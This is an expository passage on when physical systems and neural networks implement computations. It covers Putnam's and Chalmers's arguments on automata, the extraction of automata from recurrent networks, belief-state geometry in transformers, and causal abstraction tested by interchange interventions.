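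Putnam accepted that a rock does not implement every automaton with inputs and outputs, but he claimed that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with that behaviour. The view that minds depend on internal organisation would then reduce to behaviourism, which considers only what a system does. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that works out whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. They behave identically, but surely only the second tests for primes.

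Putnam's construction again covers only the inputs that the system happens to receive. Chalmers repairs it with an input memory, a part that ends up in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. In the even-or-odd example, the mapping labels the record 1, 0, 1 "even" and the record 1, 0, 0 "odd". No record needs two labels, and each new input leads to a record with the right label. If the system also has a dial to cover any states that the automaton can't reach from its starting state, the mapping satisfies every requirement so far.

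The machine that always outputs 0 therefore also implements the prime tester if someone attaches a recorder and a dial. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows from the definition. As with the black-box abstraction, whoever writes the mapping has to do the calculation. Two people who behave alike would also implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial.

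Another of Chalmers's arguments leads to behaviourism and does not involve a recorder. Partition refinement reduces any two automata with the same behaviour to the same smallest automaton, so a system that implements either of them also implements the smallest one. If that automaton is enough to produce the behaviour, one might regard the rest of the system's structure as irrelevant. Two systems that behave alike would then have the same mental properties. Chalmers concludes that to avoid behaviourism, one must either reject the principle that such extra structure is irrelevant or stop using plain automata as models of the mind.

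### States made of parts

Chalmers solves this by giving the states internal structure. In a *combinatorial state automaton* (CSA), a state is a list of components, such as the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each component has a rule that determines its next value from the components' previous values and the input. A system that implements a CSA must have a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must interact as the rules require for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

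In binary, each state of the counter from 0 to 7 has three digits, so 6 is 110. At every step the right digit flips, the middle digit flips if the right one was 1, and the left digit flips if both of the others were 1. A wheel that turns through eight positions implements the counter as a plain list of states, but it does not implement the CSA with three digits, because no part of the wheel holds the middle digit. Three linked switches could implement the CSA. If someone flipped the middle switch at 000, which would set the switches to 010, the next step would have to take them to 011.

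Without the condition on regions, we could declare that the wheel's middle digit is 1 at positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the wheel would implement the CSA after all. Chalmers shows that, in general, without some condition of this kind, a CSA is no harder to implement than the corresponding plain automaton.

Giving each component its own input memory no longer produces a false implementation, because a component's next value usually depends on the other components as well as the input. Each component would have to record all the others at every step. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. No realistic system could do this. Chalmers thinks such a system shouldn't count even if it were possible. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition but leaves the details open.

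The condition may also exclude too much. A computer with virtual memory stores a variable wherever there is space, so the variable has no fixed region. Distributed encoding causes a similar problem, because a quantity spread over several units has no region of its own. Chalmers suggests that a weaker form of independence might be enough, but he does not settle how far one can relax the condition without admitting Putnam's mappings again.

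### Limits on which states may share a cell

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that the mapping needs a limit on which physical states it may group together. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* reconstructs Godfrey-Smith's example of a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents. The machine accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and has three states: empty, 5 cents and 10 cents. Godfrey-Smith replaces the inside of the machine with a bucket of water. Each coin puts the water into a new state and produces a unique pattern of ripples. A device at the surface translates the ripples into no output, a Coke, or a Coke with 5 cents change.

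The water acts as an input memory. Sequences of up to three coins give 15 states, including the undisturbed water. The mapping labels six of them "empty", four "5 cents" and five "10 cents", and every transition is correct.

A limit based on physical similarity would exclude the bucket but still allow an ordinary machine in which, say, a lever is always in the same place when the machine holds 5 cents. Dehghani's condition that noise must not move a system between cells excludes the rock, because a slight disturbance can change the rock's state. But a sturdy clock and a dial with notches could satisfy it, unless each cell must also be a single region of similar states. Any such limit has a drawback for functionalists, who identify mental states by their roles and like high-level descriptions partly because these descriptions apply no matter what a system is made of.

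Schiller proposes that two physical states count as the same computational state only if swapping them would leave the system's organisation unchanged. This test doesn't require a general measure of similarity. An ordinary vending machine is empty after a 10-cent coin and a 5-cent coin, and also after three 5-cent coins. Swapping these two states would not affect later sales. In the bucket, the swap would change the ripples from the next coin, and the device at the surface would need a new translation. Schiller also describes a weaker test that allows such adjustments, but the bucket might pass it.

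Schiller thinks Godfrey-Smith's argument extends to CSAs. Chalmers has replied that any physical state that counts as a value of one component must work with any physical state that counts as a value of another. Godfrey-Smith considers this too strict, because it would require a part in its young condition to work with other parts in their old condition. A system can surely carry out the same computation while all its parts age together.

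Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, argues that accounts based on matching physical states to computational states can't escape Putnam's result. He replaces them with a notion of realizing a function, which he develops from physical theories. This should exclude groupings with no basis in those theories, such as Putnam's A. But a function only specifies which output goes with which input, so separating the prime tester from the machine that always outputs 0 would require more than a function.

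*Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (Scheutz, 2001) gives a formal definition of implementation that deliberately does not distinguish between *bisimilar* systems, which can match each other step by step even if one has more states. For example, an eight-state counter with a light that comes on at multiples of 4 is bisimilar to a four-state counter with a light that comes on at 0. A system's causal structure can therefore be more complex than the computation it implements. Scheutz thinks that this does not undermine the view that minds are computational, but that its consequences for functionalism are unclear.

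## Finding states in networks that process sequences

When a recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and learns a task that a small automaton could do, its activation vectors may fall into groups that behave like the automaton's states. Researchers have looked for such groups since around 1990, mostly in networks that learn *regular languages*. A language here is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton ends in an accepting state after reading any string in the set, but not after reading any other string.

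One example is the set of strings of 0s and 1s that never have three 0s in a row. An automaton for this language needs four states. Three of them record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that the string already contains three 0s in a row.

### Extracting an automaton from activations

Cleeremans and colleagues reported in 1989 that clusters of hidden activations could represent an automaton's states, and Giles and colleagues extracted complete automata in 1992. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, then asked how good the extracted automata were. Their networks have N recurrent units with activations between 0 and 1. The extraction has four steps:

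1. Divide each unit's range into q equal intervals, which cuts the activation space into q^N boxes.
2. Start from the network's initial activation vector and feed in each possible symbol. Each new box that the network reaches becomes a state, and each move becomes a transition.
3. Continue from the first vector that landed in each new box, until every state has a transition for every symbol.
4. Mark a state as accepting if the output unit is above 0.5 there, then merge equivalent states by partition refinement.

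With eight units and q = 3 there are 6,561 boxes, but the search usually visits only a small share of them.

The result depends on q. From a single network, Omlin and Giles extracted three different automata, using q = 3, 6 and 8. All three classified the 1,000 training strings correctly. The automaton from q = 3 was the one that had generated the training strings, while the other two made mistakes on new strings. Omlin and Giles therefore recommend raising q from 2 and stopping at the first automaton that gets the whole training set right, which in their experiments was always the smallest. For 25 networks that learned a ten-state automaton's language from 1,000 strings, the average error rates were:

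| Test strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automata | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| Length 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| Length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The smallest automata were far more accurate than the networks they came from. This helps someone who wants to learn the language, but it counts against the automata as descriptions of the networks, because a network and its automaton must disagree on about 4.5% of the long strings. The larger automata made mistakes on the longest strings nearly as often as the networks did, so they might be better descriptions. The error rates don't settle this, because Omlin and Giles compared the automata and networks with the true language, not with each other.

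Step 3 also assumes closure, because it follows only one vector from each box and doesn't check whether other vectors in that box would move to the same next box.

### Learning the automaton from queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the network to answer queries from L\*, a learning algorithm by Dana Angluin. L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string is in the language, and running the network on the string gives the answer. L\* uses these answers to decide which beginnings of strings need separate states. For example, "1" and "0" are both in the language, but adding "00" gives "100", which is in the language, and "000", which is not, so "1" and "0" must lead to different states.

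An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string. It is harder to answer because no one can test infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's activation space into finitely many cells and compare the proposed automaton with the automaton defined by those cells. If the two differ on a string, running the network on it shows whether the proposal or the division into cells needs correcting. If they match on every string, both could still differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues report that the method efficiently extracts accurate automata even from networks with large state vectors.

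Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, adapted another technique for learning grammars, which starts with many states and merges those that seem equivalent. They extracted faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages, and found that using more data during extraction improved the results.

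L\* groups strings by which continuations the network accepts, so two networks that accept the same strings should give the same automaton, however different their activations are. An accurate automaton found this way is good evidence about what the network does, but much weaker evidence about where it stores its states, because the cells in activation space are used only to find mistakes in the automaton.

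### The observer's choice of partition

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that extraction can return an automaton even when the network has no finite set of states. Two states are the same for information processing only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Vectors in the same small box can fail this test if the network drives them apart. Kolen ran a network with three recurrent units from a thousand starting points, all within a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps the points had begun to give different outputs, and by 50 steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. The network received no input, so these differences came only from the starting points.

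A simpler system from the same paper doubles a number x between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A if x is below one half and B otherwise. The outputs are the binary digits of the starting number, with A for 0 and B for 1, so any two different numbers eventually give different outputs. The coarsest valid grouping that preserves the output therefore puts every number in its own cell. Omlin and Giles's procedure would still return an automaton. With two boxes and a start at 0.2, the first step leads to 0.4, which is in the same box, so the procedure records a loop and stops. The automaton outputs A forever, but the real system moves on to 0.8 and outputs B. Checking the automaton against training strings would catch this error, but in general such a check covers only those strings.

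Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, add that the observer's choice can change even the kind of machine that a system resembles. In their example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and at regular intervals writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left, which gives runs such as rrrrllll. The lengths of neighbouring runs differ by at most one. Over wheels of every speed, the possible pairs of runs form a *context-free* language that no finite automaton can recognise, because it would have to count arbitrarily long runs. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the runs come in matching triples and form a *context-sensitive* language, which needs an even more powerful kind of machine. Kolen and Pollack conclude that this sort of complexity is not an objective property of the physical system.

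A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, so the result depends on pooling many wheels. Kolen and Pollack anticipate this and describe a single system whose speed drifts chaotically. A more basic reply is that a dot moving an eighth of a turn between observations is the eight-state counter again. Left and right are the counter's low and high halves, and that grouping fails closure. The observer has recorded a sequence of labels without finding states that determine one another. Choosing which output to preserve fixes the coarsest valid grouping, which has infinitely many groups for the doubling system. The objection is therefore strong against boxes that no one has tested for closure, and much weaker against groupings that pass. The observer is still free to choose the output.

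Some researchers avoided the problem by building discrete states into the network. Zeng and colleagues replaced the smooth activation function with a step function when the network classified strings, and Das and Mozer trained networks that cluster their own states. Kolen points out that good algorithms for learning regular languages already existed, so it was unclear what a network forced into this form added. He thinks this objection matters less to an engineer who only wants an automaton and will discard the network.

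### What reliability under noise requires

*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casey, 1996) presents a theorem that gives conditions under which the regions must exist, regardless of an observer's choices, and offers it as a foundation for automaton extraction. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a chapter on recurrent networks as finite-state machines, explains that a network that robustly performs the computation of a finite automaton must have a separate region of activation space for each of the automaton's states. Each region contains more than isolated points, and a network that starts anywhere in it gives the same outputs as the automaton would from the corresponding state.

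The argument starts, roughly, with two strings that lead the smallest automaton for the language to different states. There is some continuation that the automaton accepts after one string and rejects after the other. If both strings could bring the network to the same activation vector, it would have the same chance of accepting after that continuation in both cases, so it would sometimes be wrong. In a perfectly reliable network, the sets of vectors that the two strings can produce must therefore not overlap. Noise also spreads each vector into a small cloud, so each state needs a region with some volume. The chapter requires closure for the transitions between regions, with a partial map whose cells are the regions.

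Casey also claimed as a corollary that noisy networks of this kind can carry out only finite-state computations. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found a mistake in the proof, which assumed that a bounded space has room for only finitely many separate regions. Infinitely many can fit if they shrink, like the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on, which never overlap and all lie between 0 and 1. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998), Casey accepted that the proof was incorrect and gave a new one. Maass and Orponen proved a more general result, which covers networks that only have to be right more often than chance by a fixed margin.

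Casey's theorem makes two demanding assumptions, that noise never moves the state by more than a fixed distance and that the output is always correct. Rounding errors in a computer fit the first assumption, but Gaussian noise does not, because it is occasionally very large. Maass and Sontag's *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* shows that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise cannot recognise even the language of strings that begin with 0. Each step shrinks the difference between the distributions of states that follow the two possible first symbols by at least some fixed fraction. If that fraction is 1%, less than 0.7% of the difference remains after 500 steps, so the state carries almost no information about the first symbol.

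The second assumption excludes the networks that Omlin and Giles trained, which misclassified almost 5% of long strings. Omlin and Giles attribute these errors to internal states that become unstable as strings get longer. The theorem is still a reason to look for regions in such a network, but it does not guarantee that a search will find them.

*Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learn to predict languages that are not regular, including context-free and context-sensitive ones. To check that a run of a's is followed by equally many b's, for example, a unit could start at 1, halve its activation for each a and double it for each b. The unit needs a different activation for every possible count, so no grouping of activations into finitely many states is enough. This method is also sensitive to small errors. The activation is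 about 0.016 after six a's and 0.008 after seven, so an error of 0.01 can hide the difference.

### Belief states in transformers

A network that predicts the next symbol may need to track a state it can't know for certain. In a *hidden Markov model*, a Markov chain produces a symbol at each step, and an observer sees the symbols but not the states. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after each symbol. This list of probabilities is a *belief state*. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol encode belief states.

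Their first data source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. Its transition probabilities amount to a simple recipe. At each step the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then produces its own letter (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An ideal observer who starts with no information would have these beliefs:

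| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| AAB | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter maps the whole triangle into a part of itself, and repeating these maps produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The shape depends only on the data source, so Shai and colleagues could predict it before looking inside a network.

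They trained a four-layer transformer with a context of ten symbols, then recorded its *residual stream*, the vector of 64 numbers at each position to which every layer adds its results. They computed the ideal belief b for each input and used linear regression to find one matrix W and one vector c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b across inputs, where a is the recorded activation. On the last layer, the fitted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

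A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal was absent early in training and appeared gradually. A fit to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link to the activations, the regression's predictions all fell near the centre of the triangle.

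With Mess3, the fractal can't show whether the network encodes more than its next prediction, because the next-letter probabilities determine the belief exactly. Under the recipe above, the probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and the other letters follow the same pattern.

The second data source, RRXOR, can distinguish belief states from next-bit predictions. It produces two random bits, then their XOR, and then starts again. Someone who knows that a group has just started and sees its first bit should expect 0 and 1 to be equally likely next, but must remember the first bit because it helps determine the third. RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states, many with identical next-bit predictions. Shai and colleagues found that distances between belief states in the fitted activations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² =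 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). This is better evidence than the first source provides that training on the next symbol makes a network keep information about later ones.

For RRXOR, no single layer contained the whole geometry, which appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector. The last layer has to support only the next prediction, so a distinction that matters for later predictions can be lost before that layer. Later positions still have access to the earlier layers.

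According to Shai and colleagues, Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so solving the task does not require a linear encoding. However, Keenan Pepper found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks trained on these sources. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the encoded beliefs to make its predictions, so the regression alone does not rule out the problem of the letters in the pond. Their data sources also had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, the belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress it.

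### Why a belief state is not a cell

Assigning each activation of the Mess3 network to the hidden state it makes most probable gives three cells, but these cells don't work as states of the network because two activations in the same cell can move to different cells on the same input. The table shows that state 1 is the most probable after both A and AA, so both beliefs belong to the same cell. If the next letter is B, the most probable state changes to state 2 for AB but is still state 1 for AAB.

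The exact belief does have closure, because the current belief and the next letter determine the next belief. But Mess3 has infinitely many beliefs, and merging any two would lose information about future letters. A valid description that keeps all this information therefore has a continuum of possible states, and using finer boxes would not turn it into a finite automaton. For RRXOR, 36 cells would be enough.

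The two kinds of finding also support different predictions. Cells determine only whether two activations count as the same state, while belief geometry gives the distance between them, so a small change in the activation along the fitted directions should mean a small change in the beliefs.

At each position, the transformer can use all the earlier symbols, so closure of the ideal beliefs does not show that it computes each belief by updating the previous one. The regression shows that the correct belief can be read out at each position, but not how the network computed it.

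### A limit for feedforward networks

The last layer of the RRXOR transformer could lose distinctions because nothing depended on it except the next prediction. In an ordinary feedforward network that assigns a label to an input, every layer serves only the final output. This limits what grouping can find, as one can see by working backwards:

1. At the output, two states need separate cells only if they give different labels.
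2. One layer earlier, a valid grouping must send all the states in a cell to the same output cell. States that lead to the same label can share a cell, and states that lead to different labels cannot.
3. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, so the coarsest valid grouping at every layer has exactly one cell for each label that the network can produce.

This result does not apply to recurrent networks because they receive later inputs, unlike a single feedforward pass, and those inputs can reveal a difference between two states that currently give the same output.

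For the XOR network, the coarsest grouping is the map to "same" and "different", which are the output labels. The procedure would return the output labels for any network, so this result is the black-box abstraction again and doesn't favour comparing over counting as a description of the network.

The problem is clearer in a network with a real intermediate step. The network takes three bits, a, b and c. Its hidden layer computes p, which is 1 only if a and b are both 1, and passes c on unchanged. The output is 1 if p or c is 1. The hidden state (p, c) therefore gives 0 when it is (0, 0) and 1 when it is (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1). The coarsest valid grouping puts the last three states together, although p is 0 in the first of them and 1 in the other two.

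Finer groupings don't help. Five groupings keep (0, 0) on its own, and all five are valid, so closure can't single one out. Grouping by p alone is not among them, because (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same p but lead to different outputs. Predicting the output from p also requires c, and together they make up the whole hidden state. No valid grouping of whole states therefore picks out p, even though it is a real step in the calculation. Finding p requires a description in which states have parts, and a test that changes one part while holding the others fixed.

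## Abstraction between causal models

A *causal model* describes a system as a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from those of its *parents*. In the network that computes "(a and b) or c", the parents of p are a and b, and the parents of the output are p and c. If the rules contain no cycles, we can run the model by choosing the inputs and then computing each variable after its parents. Run(M) is the full list of values produced by running a model M.

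An *intervention* i overrides one or more rules and leaves the rest unchanged, which gives a new model M_i. For example, setting p to 1 replaces the rule "p = a and b" with "p = 1". If all three inputs are 0, this changes the output from 0 to 1. So p affects the output, even though no valid grouping of the network's whole hidden states identifies it.

An intervention can also replace a variable's rule with another, such as "p = a or b", but most experiments on networks set variables to fixed values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, single out two properties of these *hard* interventions. The order of interventions on different variables doesn't matter, and a later intervention on the same variable overrides an earlier one. These properties let an experimenter treat the variables as separate controls.

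A researcher who suspects that a group of units in a trained network holds p may not know which activations stand for p = 1. An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, doesn't require knowing them. The researcher runs the network on a *source* input and records the group's activations, then runs it on a *base* input with the group fixed at those activations. With base (0, 0, 0) and source (1, 1, 0), p takes the value 1 while a and b stay at 0. Several groups can take their values from different sources.

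### When two models agree about interventions

Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments that changed it through diet found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute this conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which, according to the consensus they cite, have opposite effects on heart disease.

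Suppose for simplicity that risk equals LDL minus HDL. A diet that sets LDL to 3 and HDL to 1 gives a total cholesterol of 4 and a risk of 2. A diet that sets both to 2 gives the same total but a risk of 0. Setting total cholesterol to 4 therefore has no definite effect on risk, and no model in which total cholesterol alone determines risk can agree with both diets.

Rubenstein and colleagues define what it takes for two models to agree. Besides the abstraction map τ, which translates states, they use a map ω, which translates interventions. In a version for models without randomness, a high-level model H is an *exact transformation* of a low-level model L if

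τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every permitted low-level intervention i.

Intervening on the detailed system and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model under it. This is the closure equation with interventions in place of time steps. The original definition covers models with random inputs, for which the two routes must give every high-level state the same probability.

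Rubenstein and colleagues also put two conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that someone could in principle carry it out. And if one low-level intervention only adds further settings to another, the same must be true of their high-level counterparts. To see why the second condition is needed, suppose that X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the high-level variable Y is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes Y equal to 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes Y equal to 0. An experimenter can add the second low-level setting to the first, but the corresponding high-level interventions can't be combined, because Y can't be set to both 1 and 0. This can happen even when the two models' probabilities match perfectly.

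Whether a high-level model is exact depends on which interventions are permitted. Suppose two causes, W₁ and W₂, determine two effects, Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂ and Z₂ = 2W₁. Each cause adds three times its own value to the sum of the effects, so the average effect is always three times the average cause. The two averages therefore form a valid high-level model, provided that experimenters always set both causes together. If they can set W₁ alone, the average cause still varies with W₂, so no setting of the average corresponds to that intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models and stress that their examples would no longer be exact if the set of interventions were larger.

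### Removing the freedom to choose ω

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that exact transformation can relate models that differ in important ways, partly because a particular choice of probabilities can hide a difference. Suppose a lamp's state is the XOR of a switch and a fair coin. Flipping the switch always changes the lamp, but the lamp is on half the time whichever way the switch is set. A model in which the lamp depends only on the coin gives the same probabilities under every intervention, so it counts as an exact transformation even though its switch does nothing. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a *uniform transformation*, which must hold for any choice of probabilities. The coin-only model doesn't meet this requirement, because if the coin always lands the same way, the switch determines the lamp's state in the original model but still has no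 effect in the coin-only one.

They also object that if a researcher can choose ω separately from τ, a clever choice may hide a mismatch between the interventions at the two levels. In what Beckers and Halpern call an *abstraction*, τ determines ω. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates their rule that a low-level setting corresponds to a high-level setting if τ maps all the low-level states with the first setting to exactly the high-level states with the second.

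In an election example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and the high-level model includes only the number of yes votes in each group and the winner. Fixing all 33 votes in one group, 20 of them as yes, corresponds to setting that group's yes count to 20. Fixing only one vote as yes has no high-level counterpart, because the group's yes count could still be anywhere from 1 to 33, and no setting of the count matches that range.

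*Strong abstraction* also requires every possible intervention on the high-level model to have a low-level counterpart. *Constructive abstraction* adds a restriction on τ. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) defines this restriction by dividing the low-level variables into one non-empty group for each high-level variable, and possibly a leftover group that has no counterpart in the high-level model. A separate map computes each high-level variable from its own group. The election model has this form because each total depends only on the votes in its group.

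Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice. It leaves a researcher little freedom beyond choosing the groups and their maps, because these determine τ, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out, and τ determines ω. Constructive abstraction resembles Chalmers's requirement that each component of an automaton's state have its own physical region.

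### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists sometimes show a subject two pairs of objects and ask whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. Two circles and two stars count as alike, because both pairs are equal. A circle with a square and a star with a moon also count as alike, because both pairs are unequal. Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this *hierarchical equality* task for a worked example with four binary inputs. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

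1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
2. B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
3. C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

Their network has four input units, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. All the units after the input use ReLU. The first hidden layer compares the members of each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one unit in each pair is above 0, so h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. Call this d₁, and call the other difference d₂ = h₃ + h₄. The rest of the network computes

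k₁ = ReLU(d₁ − d₂), k₂ = ReLU(d₂ − d₁), k₃ = d₁, k₄ = d₂

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of y = 0 means "alike", and anything above 0 means "not alike". With binary inputs there are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | Second hidden layer | Sum at the output unit | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Alike |
| Equal | Unequal | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike |
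| Unequal | Equal | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Unequal | Unequal | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1.98 | 0 | Alike |

The example works only with the minus signs on the last two weights, but at least one circulating copy of the paper gives these weights as 0.99. With those values, the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs are unequal, would produce a sum of 1.98 and the answer "not alike". The network would then be testing whether both pairs are equal, which is a different task.

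A larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* confirms the signs. Its output is |d₁ − d₂| − (1 − ε)d₁ − (1 − ε)d₂, where ε is a small number, and setting ε to 0.01 gives the sum used here. That version has a different error, which is that its two labels are swapped. It labels an input "True", meaning alike, when the output is above 0, but the output is above 0 when exactly one pair is equal. The smaller network avoids this problem because y = 0 means "alike".

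### One interchange intervention at both levels

To show that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, Geiger and colleagues match each Aᵢ with the input unit xᵢ, B₁ with the group {h₁, h₂}, B₂ with {h₃, h₄}, and C with the output unit. The map for each hidden group gives 1 if its two units are equal and 0 otherwise. They put the second hidden layer in the leftover group.

Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 1, 0), whose first pair is equal and second pair unequal, and the source input is (0, 1, 0, 0), whose first pair is unequal and second pair equal. During the base run, the low-level intervention fixes h₁ and h₂ at their source values, and the corresponding high-level intervention fixes B₁ at its source value.

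| | Base | Source | Base after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| First hidden layer | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Second hidden layer | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B₁, B₂ in the algorithm | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| C in the algorithm | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two levels agree, because the network and the algorithm both answer "alike" after the intervention, although both answer "not alike" on the base and on the source. The experiment is informative because it changes only one part of the state. Copying the whole first hidden layer from the source would have made the network give the source's answer.

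On binary inputs, each hidden pair is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so d₁ and d₂ are always 0 or 1. The four cases in the earlier table therefore cover every combination of base and sources. The algorithm gives the right answer in all four, so there is no need to try the remaining interchange interventions one by one. In the larger network, an input consists of four shapes, each of three possible kinds, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that checks the abstraction.

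They also show that any such mapping breaks down into three operations. *Marginalisation* drops variables, here the second hidden layer, and links their parents directly to their children. *Variable merge* combines several variables, here h₁ and h₂, into one. *Value merge* then treats several values as the same, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "unequal". The coarse-grainings of whole states in earlier examples used only value merge.

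### What the test can reject

A mapping to the wrong units can fail even if those units hold the right information. The unit k₃ in the second hidden layer equals d₁, which on binary inputs is 0 when the first pair is equal and 1 when it isn't. A regression would therefore recover B₁ from k₃ without error. But suppose we map B₁ to k₃ and run the network on the base (0, 0, 0, 0), with k₃ fixed at its value from the source (1, 0, 0, 0). The sum at the output unit is −0.99, so the network outputs "alike". Under the corresponding intervention, the algorithm has B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, so it outputs "not alike". The outputs differ because k₁ also depends on the first pair and still has its value from the base.

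The test can also reject an algorithm that behaves correctly. For example, a rival algorithm could compare A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, then check whether the two results match. On binary inputs, both the rival and the original output 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so we can't distinguish them by their inputs and outputs alone.

The hidden units can rule out the rival algorithm. Every hidden unit in the network is 0 on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), but the rival algorithm needs a variable that is 1 on the first input, where A₁ = A₃, and 0 on the second. No map can give two values for the same hidden activations, and the input units can't be used because they already belong to A₁ to A₄. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that an abstraction always fails when a group of units has the same activations on two inputs that require different high-level values.

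The network produces the right outputs for both algorithms but implements only one of them, so Putnam's claim that the right outputs are enough to implement an algorithm fails here. But this result depends on the rule that each high-level variable must have its own group of units. Trained networks with distributed encoding often don't fit that rule, and relaxing it allows more mappings.

### Checking one variable at a time

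A constructive abstraction can also be checked one high-level variable at a time. For B₁, computing h₁ and h₂ from the inputs and then testing whether they are equal must give the same result as comparing A₁ with A₂ directly. This check takes four cases, as does the one for B₂. For C, running the rest of the network from the first hidden layer must give the same answer as comparing B₁ with B₂. Each hidden pair has three possible values, so this check takes nine cases.

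*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) generalizes this idea using category theory. A causal model without randomness can be represented as a *functor*, which assigns a set of values to each variable and a function to each rule. An abstraction is a *natural transformation*, a family of maps that must agree with every rule in the way just described. Jenner's structure-preserving maps impose one such equation on whole states, whereas a natural transformation imposes one for each rule.

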